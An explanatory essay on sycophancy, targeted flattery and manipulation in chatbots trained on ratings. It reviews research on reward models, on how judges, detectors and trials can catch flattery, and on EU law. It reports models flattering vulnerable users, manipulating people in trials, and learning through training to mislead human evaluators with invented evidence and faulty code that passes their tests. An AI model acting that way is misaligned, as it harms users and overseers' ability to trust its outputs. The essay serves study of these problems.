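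Chatbots that remember their users have more clues about them. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A conversation with a different person also raised it, while long impersonal text slightly lowered it, so some of the effect comes from having any personal material in the context. The effect also varies by model. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that memory profiles did not make Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic, and that earlier conversations with the user did not make GPT 5.1 more sycophantic.

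### One score for raters who disagree

Targeting depends on what information the model has about a user. A separate problem is that a reward model, which scores answers during training, usually isn't given information about who made each choice, so it gives one score to an answer that some people need and others would rather skip.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They imagine a chatbot that advises American pupils on applying to college. It asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Most users are well off and prefer other information, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This saves the richer pupils a little time, but the poorer ones may never find out how they could afford college.

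Suppose that 80% of the pupils are well off and lose 1 unit of benefit by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning the grant gives an average benefit of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 units, yet it loses 80% of comparisons. If the poorer pupils gained only 0.1 units, mentioning the grant would do more harm than good, but every pupil would make the same choice as before, so the data would be identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

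A standard reward model, fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula, instead ranks answers by what voting theorists call the Borda count. With enough data, and every pair compared equally often, an answer's place depends on the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. This can differ from majority rule, as another invented example shows:

| Reply | Ranking by 60% of raters | Ranking by 40% of raters | Comparisons won |
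|---|---|---|---|
| Praise only | 1st | 3rd | 60% |
| Praise and an objection | 2nd | 1st | 70% |
| Objection only | 3rd | 2nd | 20% |

Most raters prefer pure praise to praise with an objection, but praise with an objection gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to the blunt reply. If the developer left the blunt reply out of the comparisons, pure praise would score highest. Whether a model learns to flatter can therefore depend on which replies the raters see, as well as on who the raters are.

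Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range is a sign that raters disagree because of something the data doesn't record. They tried this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. In one version of the method, the answer explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined.

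A developer can then favour answers that score tolerably even at the bottom of their range. The researchers tested this with prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its safety rules. A standard reward model scored the rule-breaking answer higher for 25.1% of these prompts, compared with 13.4% for the best cautious version. That version was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness (66.2% compared with 68.2%).

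Checking how much ratings vary can reveal harm to a minority if the people harmed by an answer rate it low. But if insecure users love the flattery aimed at them, and nobody else receives it, the ratings will vary little and the harm can go unnoticed.

### Objectives that protect the worst-off group

Instead of raising the average score, a developer could train a model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose choosing the model π that maximises:

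min over groups u of F_u(π) − β × KL(π, starting model)

F_u(π) is the average score that group u's own reward model gives the model's answers. The last term penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Each training step finds the group with the lowest average and adjusts the model to raise that group's average.

The researchers show why one reward model isn't enough, using two groups of raters with conflicting preferences, both simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70.4% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second fell to 42%, below chance. They also prove a lower limit on the loss to a minority, which rises as the group gets smaller or its preferences more distinctive. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference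 Averaging* (2026) finds in a controlled experiment that averaging preferences systematically disadvantages minority groups, and argues for preserving their differences when fitting the reward model.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tried their method on film reviews, with 80% of raters preferring positive reviews and 20% preferring short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while the new objective produced reviews that were both positive and short. These preferences barely conflict, since a review can easily satisfy both.

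They then compared how often each model beat an untrained version, judged by each group's preferences. In one test, a single reward model fitted to six times as many majority raters as minority raters produced a model that won 58.1% of the time with the majority and 46.7% with the minority. With the worst-off objective, the win rates were 57.8% and 55.6%. Each figure comes from only about 50 prompts, so even the minority's gain could be due to chance, but minorities did better with this objective in all three datasets.

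The majority would lose more if the groups wanted incompatible things. A very small group with unusual tastes could then make the model worse for everyone else, which is a reason to think carefully about which groups to protect. The method also has to discover the groups. It starts with a guess about who belongs together, fits a reward model to each group, reassigns people to the group whose model best predicts their choices, and repeats. With 60 simulated users and two groups, this took four rounds. A vulnerable 2% who rarely rate anything would be much harder to find.

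Later work has tried to make such methods more practical. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) calculates how much data this kind of objective needs, and finds that identifying the worst-off group requires additional data and is harder when another group is nearly as badly off. *MPO* (2025) describes practical limitations of the original method and proposes combining different preferences in a separate step after training.

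None of this helps if a developer uses approval ratings to decide which users are worst off. Suppose honest replies get an average rating of 0.6 from ordinary users but 0.4 from insecure ones, who find them hurtful. The insecure users then count as the worst-off group, and training will raise their score by the easiest means. That may be flattery, in which case an objective designed to protect these users would harm them. To avoid this, the developer would have to define "worst off" by what happens to people, such as whether they lose money or become more isolated.

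Training a model to suit each person has a similar drawback. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for this approach, but accepts that a model that knows a user's biases and emotional weaknesses in detail could use them to manipulate the user. A model that would tell a poorer student about the Pell Grant might also tell a lonely student whatever kept them talking.

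### When training makes mistakes harder to notice

Training may lower the chance of noticing used in the harm formula. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long stories and write computer programs, then asked people to judge the results. The 35 people who judged the answers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

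Training raised the share of outputs that people judged correct by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but hardly increased the share that were actually correct. In one of the two story experiments, people caught 59.0% of wrong answers before training and 34.9% after it. A developer who counted reported mistakes would therefore have seen a drop of about two-fifths with no real improvement. The trained model learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and some of its faulty programs passed all the tests that people wrote for them.

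Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in this experiment. The code cut the stories so short that the model didn't have enough information to find the right answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model wasn't given the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being true.

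When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories, used a newer Llama model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward by becoming less accurate. They repeated only one of the three original experiments and did not repeat the tests with people. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers. Carroll, one of the critics, had also helped lead the 2024 experiment on vulnerable users, so was not inclined to dismiss the danger.

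*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers, who argue that many companies have to shorten texts in training and that real judges rarely have time to check a long document. The second point suggests that the danger is greatest when neither the model nor the person scoring it can find out what is true, because the model can then improve its score only by becoming more convincing. It doesn't establish that standard training generally makes models misleading.

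A chatbot giving personal advice often lacks relevant facts that ratings can't supply. It usually hears only one side of a quarrel, and the person who told it that side also rates its answer. If it advises someone on opening a café without seeing the lease, it can't learn the rent from that person's thumbs-up, but it can learn to sound sure that the plan will work.

### From simulated users to real ones

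Simulations can show that training on ratings can produce targeting, but not how often this happens in real products. In the 2024 experiment, the simulated users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement because the researchers had told the models playing them what those users wanted. Real gamblers may resent a chatbot that tells them to keep gambling, or may never rate its replies. Williams and colleagues acknowledge other unrealistic features, such as a booking tool that always fails. They argue that their results matter if even a small fraction of real users would reward harmful replies.

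The ratings of Claude that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that some would, although Anthropic's preference model did not favour the same kind of reply. A company that combines ratings with tests of accuracy and safety may or may not cancel out a gain as small as 0.007, depending on how much weight it gives each and whether its tests include vulnerable users.

Companies train on live reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Meta researchers describe a reward model that predicts whether users will respond to a reply with a "Love" reaction. Across ten earlier updates, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions after release. The researchers combine it with checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because on its own it would overvalue a positive tone. The high correlation means the model predicts the average user's reaction well,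 but it would be just as high if an update pleased 2% of users by encouraging something that harmed them.

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update was easier to catch than targeted flattery would be, because it flattered nearly everyone, including people who disliked it and complained within days. If a model flattered only those who welcomed it, they would rarely complain, and everyone else would see nothing wrong. A developer could test for targeting by asking a model the same questions before and after it trains on ratings, varying only what the model is told about the user. If the answers became more flattering only for isolated or insecure users, the ratings would be the likely cause. Outsiders can compare a released model's answers to different kinds of users, but without the earlier version they can't tell whether training on ratings caused any difference.

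## Who should judge a model for flattery and manipulation?

Users can't report harm they haven't noticed, and no other single judge can detect every problem, so a developer needs several kinds. A clinician can say whether a reply to a suicidal person was safe. A stranger reading the conversation may see flattery that the user missed, and a controlled trial can show whether the model's replies changed what people did.

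| Judge | What a developer can learn | What is likely to be missed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People from groups at risk | Which replies appeal to them and why | Harm they haven't noticed | Careful recruitment and safeguards |
| Clinicians and other specialists | Whether a reply meets professional standards | What the user did next | Several experts' time for each reply |
| Outside readers | Whether a reply looks like flattery | Facts missing from the conversation | Modest payments to many readers |
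| Controlled trials | Whether the model changed beliefs or behaviour | Rare, slow or serious harm | Hundreds or thousands of participants |
| Simulated users | How replies change with one detail about the user | Whether a real person would have been swayed | Little, once the test exists |
| Automated judges | How common a behaviour is in thousands of replies | Anything their instructions or training left out | Little, apart from human ratings to check them |

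### How often clinicians agree

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped improve GPT-5. Some wrote ideal answers, while others rated the model's replies or gave general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to people in serious difficulty, and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The experts agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

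Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so these figures are less impressive than they look. One way to correct for chance is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between clinicians to check VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users. Six clinicians employed by Spring Health, the company behind the test, rated 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users. Three clinicians judged each conversation on five points, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user towards human help. Pairs of clinicians disagreed about 17% of the time, compared with about 72% if they had given the same mix of ratings at random. This gives an alpha of 0.77, where 1 means perfect agreement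 and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

That is good agreement, but the remaining disagreements were often serious. In the most common kind, which accounted for 27.5% of them, one clinician called a reply best practice and another said it had high potential for harm.

Clinicians agree more when the question is narrow. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians, some of them trainees, answered detailed questions about 151 conversations involving suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or drug and alcohol misuse. Pairs gave the same answer 89.4% of the time overall, but only 65.7% on the severity of a user's suicide risk. They agreed 98.2% of the time on the chatbot's clinical judgement. Chatbots rarely failed on that point, averaging 99.8 out of 100 across the benchmark, and raters who seldom see a failure will agree most of the time whatever their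 skill.

Raters can disagree even when they follow the same instructions. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used the same scoring guide to rate 360 replies on eight qualities. Their consistency ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. Interviews showed that they applied different clinical frameworks. For example, one might value a warm reply because it keeps a distressed person talking, while another might worry that it encourages dependence. If they score it 5 and 1, the average of 3 represents neither opinion, so a developer would learn more by recording both scores and the reasons for them.

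Clinicians are also the wrong experts to judge much everyday flattery. They can recognise validation that might reinforce suicidal thinking, which VERA-MH classes as harmful, but an accountant would judge the café plan better.

### Involving people at risk

Researchers can study vulnerable people without exposing them to a chatbot that might harm them. In 2025, Pilyoung Kim and colleagues showed two transcripts to 284 children aged 11 to 15 and a parent of each child. In both, a chatbot helped with an everyday social problem, but in one it talked like a friend and in the other it was open about being a machine. The children more often preferred the friend-like version. Those who did reported more stress and anxiety, and worse relationships with family and friends, than the other children.

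A developer who asked these children only which chatbot they liked would therefore have favoured the one that appealed most to those who were struggling. Their answers are still valuable for identifying which children might become attached to such a chatbot, but they can't show whether the attachment would be good for them.

Researchers can run trials with patients if the chatbot is meant to help and someone monitors the conversations. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, with 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Half used it for four weeks while the rest waited, and those who used it improved more. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. With similar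 supervision, researchers could compare two supportive chatbots that differ in how readily they agree with patients.

Researchers can also measure a harmless action in place of a harmful one. Fred Heiding and Simon Lermen sent 108 older volunteers AI-written phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a malicious link. About 11% clicked. Nobody lost any savings by clicking, but the experiment can't show how many people would have gone on to hand over their bank details.

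People at risk can help write a test as well as take it. When Bentley and colleagues developed VERA-MH's scoring rules, they consulted people who had experienced mental illness or suicidal thoughts. Someone who has recovered from mania may recognise a reply that would have encouraged it, even if they did not see the danger at the time.

### What outside readers notice

Batzner and colleagues objected that researchers were calling models sycophantic without asking people how they perceived the replies. Two new questionnaires address this.

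Rehani and colleagues developed the Social Sycophancy Scale in four studies. In the first three, a total of 877 people each read a conversation between a chatbot and someone else, then rated the chatbot. The researchers began with 30 statements and ended with eight, which measure three things:

- uncritical agreement, such as supporting the user's view and not questioning their assumptions
- obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery and eagerness to please
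- excitement, such as enthusiasm about the conversation

Readers liked excitement and disliked obsequiousness. In the second and third studies, trust had a correlation of about 0.25 with excitement and between −0.26 and −0.34 with obsequiousness. Its correlation with uncritical agreement was close to zero, even though readers noticed it. In the second study, they rated a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic 4.46 out of 5 for uncritical agreement, and one instructed to challenge the user 2.70.

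Outside readers may notice that a chatbot agrees with everything and still trust it just as much. A developer who asks them whether a chatbot seems trustworthy could miss the problem, but would probably find it by asking whether the chatbot ever questioned the user. The researchers didn't ask the original users for ratings, so the studies can't show how much sycophancy blindness there was.

The scale also can't distinguish deserved agreement from undeserved, so a chatbot that supports a user who is wrong can get the same score as one that supports a user who is right. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know something about the subject, and often something the user left out.

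For *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) wrote replies to conflicts at work and in private life at five levels of validation: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. The 1,003 participants saw more sycophancy as the level rose, with a particularly large jump between affirmative and sycophantic. Trust and perceived competence peaked at the neutral or affirmative level and then fell.

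Perceived warmth mostly followed the same pattern, but rose again for hyper-sycophantic replies about personal relationships. Participants may have taken extravagant support in these conflicts as a sign of caring. Readers are therefore less likely to object to flattery about personal conflicts, where Cheng and colleagues found that it can make people less willing to apologise.

### Automated judges

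Human readers are too slow to check every reply, so developers ask language models to apply the same scoring rules. In their fourth study, Rehani and colleagues had three models rate all 838 conversations from which the examples in the second and third studies came. All three reliably distinguished the sycophantic chatbot from the other one. The table shows how many points higher they rated the sycophantic chatbot, on scales from 1 to 5.

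| | People, second study | People, third study | GPT-4 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 1.76 | 1.19 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 2.24 |
| Obsequiousness | 1.65 | 1.27 | 2.09 | 2.45 | 1.97 |
| Excitement | 0.42 | 0.40 | 2.16 | 2.21 | 1.85 |

The models' scores showed a much bigger difference in excitement than people's did. Perhaps the models rated a chatbot higher on everything once they had judged it sycophantic overall. A developer who trusted these scores might mistake enthusiasm that readers like for a large part of the problem and remove it.

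Yu and Rau found something similar with four newer models, each of which rated every reply 100 times. The models put the five levels in the right order, but their scores differed from people's. A model judge can help a developer decide which of two versions flatters more. It is less suitable for enforcing a pass mark, because a model's score of 4 may not mean the same as a person's. Yu and Rau recommend checking a model's ratings against people's or using several models as judges.

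The order was also fairly easy to get right, since the researchers had written the replies to differ. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) set a harder test using everyday advice. They asked 17 models whether things such as cleaning up after pets were good or bad, repeating each question 30 times. If a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time, they asked again in a new conversation, with a user who preferred the opposite verdict. They counted a reply as sycophantic if the model switched to the user's side. Models switched in 5% to 56% of replies, depending on the model, and more capable models switched less often.

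The researchers then trained detectors to identify the sycophantic replies from their text alone. They scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen sycophantic reply higher than a randomly chosen fair one. Random guessing would score 50%. One detector averaged 66.7% on models from the family it had trained on, and 59.5% on models from other families. Two general-purpose language models, used as judges without extra training, averaged 59.0% and 53.6% across the five families.

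Training on many models at once gave better results. A detector trained on nine open models reached 79.5% on OpenAI's GPT models, although the researchers used a different procedure for this test, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the others. Even this detector would produce many false alarms. About 12% of the GPT models' replies were sycophantic. If the scores for sycophantic and other replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the developer sets the detector to catch 80% of sycophantic replies, then out of every 1,000 replies it would correctly flag about 96 and wrongly flag about 330.

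Flattery is hard to detect because a reply may look reasonable until someone sees what the model would have told a user with a different opinion. Jiang and colleagues also told the models not to mention the user's preference, which removed clues that a real reply might contain. But a developer with access to the model can vary the user's opinion, as the researchers did to create their data, instead of relying on a detector.

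### When a model stands in for a clinician

Automated judges do better when clinicians have written detailed rules for them. For K-Bench, GPT-4o matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 89.4%. A consensus contains fewer individual mistakes than a single clinician's judgements, so it is easier to agree with, and the higher figure doesn't show that GPT-4o is a better judge than a clinician.

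Suppose every item has two possible answers and each clinician independently gets it right with probability p. Two clinicians then agree with probability:

p² + (1 − p)²

For this to equal 89.4%, p must be about 94.4%. So if the consensus is nearly always right, a typical clinician would match it about 94% of the time, much like GPT-4o. This comparison is only rough, because clinicians can make the same mistakes and some items had more than two answers. Vowels and colleagues also calibrated the judge on the same 151 conversations, so it might do less well on new ones.

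VERA-MH's judge improved as the test developed. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), an early version matched individual clinicians, who had received little training in the scoring rules, on only 41% to 60% of ratings, depending on the question. In the later study by Bentley and colleagues, a GPT-4o judge agreed with the clinicians' consensus at an alpha of 0.81. But four different models caught only 77% to 85% of the replies that the consensus rated as having high potential for harm. Their ratings changed little when they repeated the task, but consistent ratings can still be wrong.

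In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), an automated judge's ratings correlated at 0.49 with those of individual clinicians, while clinicians' ratings correlated at 0.41 with one another's. The automated judge may be a useful substitute for one more clinician, but both correlations are too low to leave a difficult case to a single judge, human or automated.

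Models may also misjudge what persuades people. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), 25 AI researchers compared persuasive messages and tended to favour those that resonated emotionally, while model judges gave more credit to structured logic. If ordinary users react as these researchers did, an automated judge could fail to flag a message that persuades them by stirring their emotions.

### How realistic simulated users are

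Researchers can simulate a user in the same crisis hundreds of times without harming anyone. They can also change one detail, such as whether the user has friends, and see how the model's reply changes. The results are only useful if the simulated users resemble the people they represent.

Vowels and colleagues statistically compared the wording of simulated users' messages with that of 50 conversations between real people and another mental health chatbot, and found considerable overlap. But the real conversations came from studies that had excluded people at risk, so the comparison could only cover simulated users who weren't in danger, and didn't test whether the simulated suicidal users were realistic.

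Clinicians in the study by Bentley and colleagues gave simulated users an average of 3.43 out of 5 for how realistically they presented their problems, but only 2.89 for how they communicated. Some clinicians found the simulated users repetitive. The simulated users also didn't follow their instructions closely. Clinicians' ratings of how openly the simulated users disclosed suicidal thoughts matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. This matters because suicidal thoughts are hardest for a chatbot to recognise when people only hint at them. Clinicians in the auditing study rated its simulated users higher, giving them 4.15 out of 5 for realism.

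A simulated user that writes in a realistic style may still make unrealistic choices. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model tries to talk another into handing over money. Fan and colleagues used this test as the basis for the chatbot that asked people for money without stating a purpose. It succeeded much less often with people than OpenAI had reported with models.

Only about 45 people talked to this chatbot without first taking the LLMimic tutorial, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 46%, compared with up to 57% for models. The conversations and instructions may also have differed from OpenAI's. No real money was involved, so people were probably more generous than usual, and the gap could be larger in real life. Fan and colleagues suggest that people are harder to persuade because they think about the other side's motives and credibility.

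The comparison shows that a simulation can overstate how easily people give in, at least to a request for money, perhaps because the money is imaginary. Simulations could also understate how easily people are influenced in other ways. For example, a model playing a lonely user can't become attached to a chatbot over several months, as a real person might.

### What only a trial can show

Trials by Akbulut and colleagues show why counting manipulative cues is not enough. Gemini 3 Pro tried to steer people in two versions of the trials. In the first, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics. In the second, they gave it the same hidden goals but told it not to deceive people or invent facts. An automated judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the first version's replies about public policy and 8.8% of the second's.

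On public policy, the manipulative version and the other version were about equally good at changing people's minds and getting them to sign a petition, although anyone reading the transcripts would probably conclude that the manipulative one was far more dangerous. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less influence on beliefs, perhaps because people recognised them. On investments and food supplements, the manipulative version was more effective by some measures.

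The manipulative replies are objectionable even when they fail, because they try to get around people's reasoning. A developer therefore needs evidence of both the tactics a model uses and its effect on people. If it looks only at tactics, it may approve a polite model that is just as good at steering people. A model that lies to everybody could also pass a test of outcomes alone if its lies don't work.

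Simulated users would not have been a reliable substitute for people here either. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated users than in those with people, probably because simulated users interacted with the model differently.

### What developers disclose

Developers publish test results in documents called system cards or model cards, but they use different judges. Google's manipulation results for Gemini 3 Pro come from trials with people that used the methods Akbulut and colleagues describe. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes scores from an automated audit, in which one model tests Claude and another grades the conversations for sycophancy and encouraging delusions. OpenAI reports clinicians' ratings alongside automated scores for mental health and emotional reliance, and says it will add both subjects to its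 standard tests before release.

OpenAI's two sets of results show how much the choice of judge might matter. In the automated test, the share of undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%. The clinicians found a reduction of only 39%. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, whereas the automated test compared it with an earlier GPT-5, so the difference doesn't prove that the automated judge was too generous. However, OpenAI used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its progress, and a model can learn to satisfy a guide without becoming equally good at things the guide doesn't cover.

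An average can also hide a weakness. Overall scores on K-Bench ranged from 81 to 99 out of 100 across 125 combinations of model and settings, but scores for whether the chatbot asked enough to understand the danger ranged from 22 to 93. A supportive chatbot that never asks whether someone has a plan to kill themselves could still get a respectable overall score.

Test designers disagree about how much to publish. Vowels and colleagues keep K-Bench's prompts and transcripts private so that developers can't train their models on them. Bentley and colleagues publish VERA-MH's code, which lets others check it. Outsiders found the faults in Wen and colleagues' experiment on misleading answers, for example, because they could examine its code. A sensible compromise would be to publish the scoring rules, a sample of conversations and the judges' agreement rates, and keep the remaining conversations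 private for future tests.

### The average consumer and the vulnerable one

European Union law already specifies whose reactions count when a company influences its customers. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, courts normally consider how a practice would affect the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". If a company aims a practice at a particular group, they consider the average member of that group instead.

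The directive gives extra protection to people who are especially vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. If a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group of such people, and the company could reasonably have foreseen this, the test is how the practice would affect an average member of that group. The company then can't defend itself by arguing that most customers would have seen through the practice.

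Judges have to decide how the average consumer, who is not a statistical average, would typically react. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that even this reasonably careful person may have cognitive biases. One could therefore argue that flattery can mislead ordinary adults as well as vulnerable ones.

A chatbot that used compliments to sell a subscription could clearly raise questions under the directive. The café planner would have a weaker case, because the directive protects decisions about buying, keeping and using products, not about giving up a job. The rule on vulnerable groups is also hard to apply to chatbots. A model trained on ratings may single people out by any detail that correlates with generous ratings, such as a favourite colour in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. People who share such a detail may not form a recognisable group.

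The EU's AI Act covers decisions of any kind. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision, with a similar condition about significant harm. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities applies even if the system wasn't meant to distort behaviour. A developer might therefore be liable if its model learned from ratings to target vulnerable people.

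The European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines say that the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities doesn't necessarily cover loneliness, because anyone can experience it. Exploiting someone's loneliness could still break the ban on manipulation.

The condition of significant harm also makes these bans hard to test in advance. Akbulut and colleagues studied only smaller effects for ethical reasons, but they say that small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society. A regulator would have to decide whether a model that makes trial participants lose part of a small bonus is reasonably likely to make someone else lose their savings.

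### Whether protecting vulnerable users makes a model worse for others

A chatbot designed around its most vulnerable users could become tiresome for everyone else. A novelist doesn't want a helpline number after every dark chapter, and someone celebrating a new job may not want a list of risks.

Because crises are rare, even a good detector will mostly flag people who aren't in one. Suppose that 0.15% of a million users show signs of suicidal intent in a given week, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag nearly 10,000. A wrong flag does little harm if the chatbot only asks a gentle question, but ending the conversation could do a lot, since some of those people may be upset and have nobody else to talk to.

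Developers can test a safeguard with users who are at risk and users who are not, to see whether it helps one group but makes the chatbot worse for the other. In VERA-MH, a chatbot gets a lower rating if it asks unnecessary safety questions, and 40 of K-Bench's 200 simulated users are not at risk.

Some safeguards may have almost no downside for other users. OpenAI tested summaries that help ChatGPT recognise gradually emerging risks of suicide or violence. In everyday conversations, people had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. This is encouraging, but the result comes from the company's internal testing and doesn't concern flattery. A safeguard that doesn't affect ordinary conversations is also easier to accept than one that changes the model's manner with everyone.

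Less flattery might even please most people. Participants in Yu and Rau's study trusted moderately supportive replies more than gushing ones. But Naveed and Fain's participants were less satisfied with a model that was more accurate and disagreed more readily. A developer can probably remove extravagant praise without annoying many users, but may have to accept lower ratings if it wants the model to point out that a café plan leaves out rent, even though this would help ordinary users too.

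A conflict remains when a reply that most people enjoy is dangerous for a few. Clinicians can help estimate the danger, and trials can measure what everyone else would lose without it. Neither can determine how much inconvenience to a million people is justified to prevent one death. At present the developer usually makes that decision, although it profits from keeping the million people happy. That is a good reason for the developer to publish the results for each group separately, and for a regulator to be able to overrule it.
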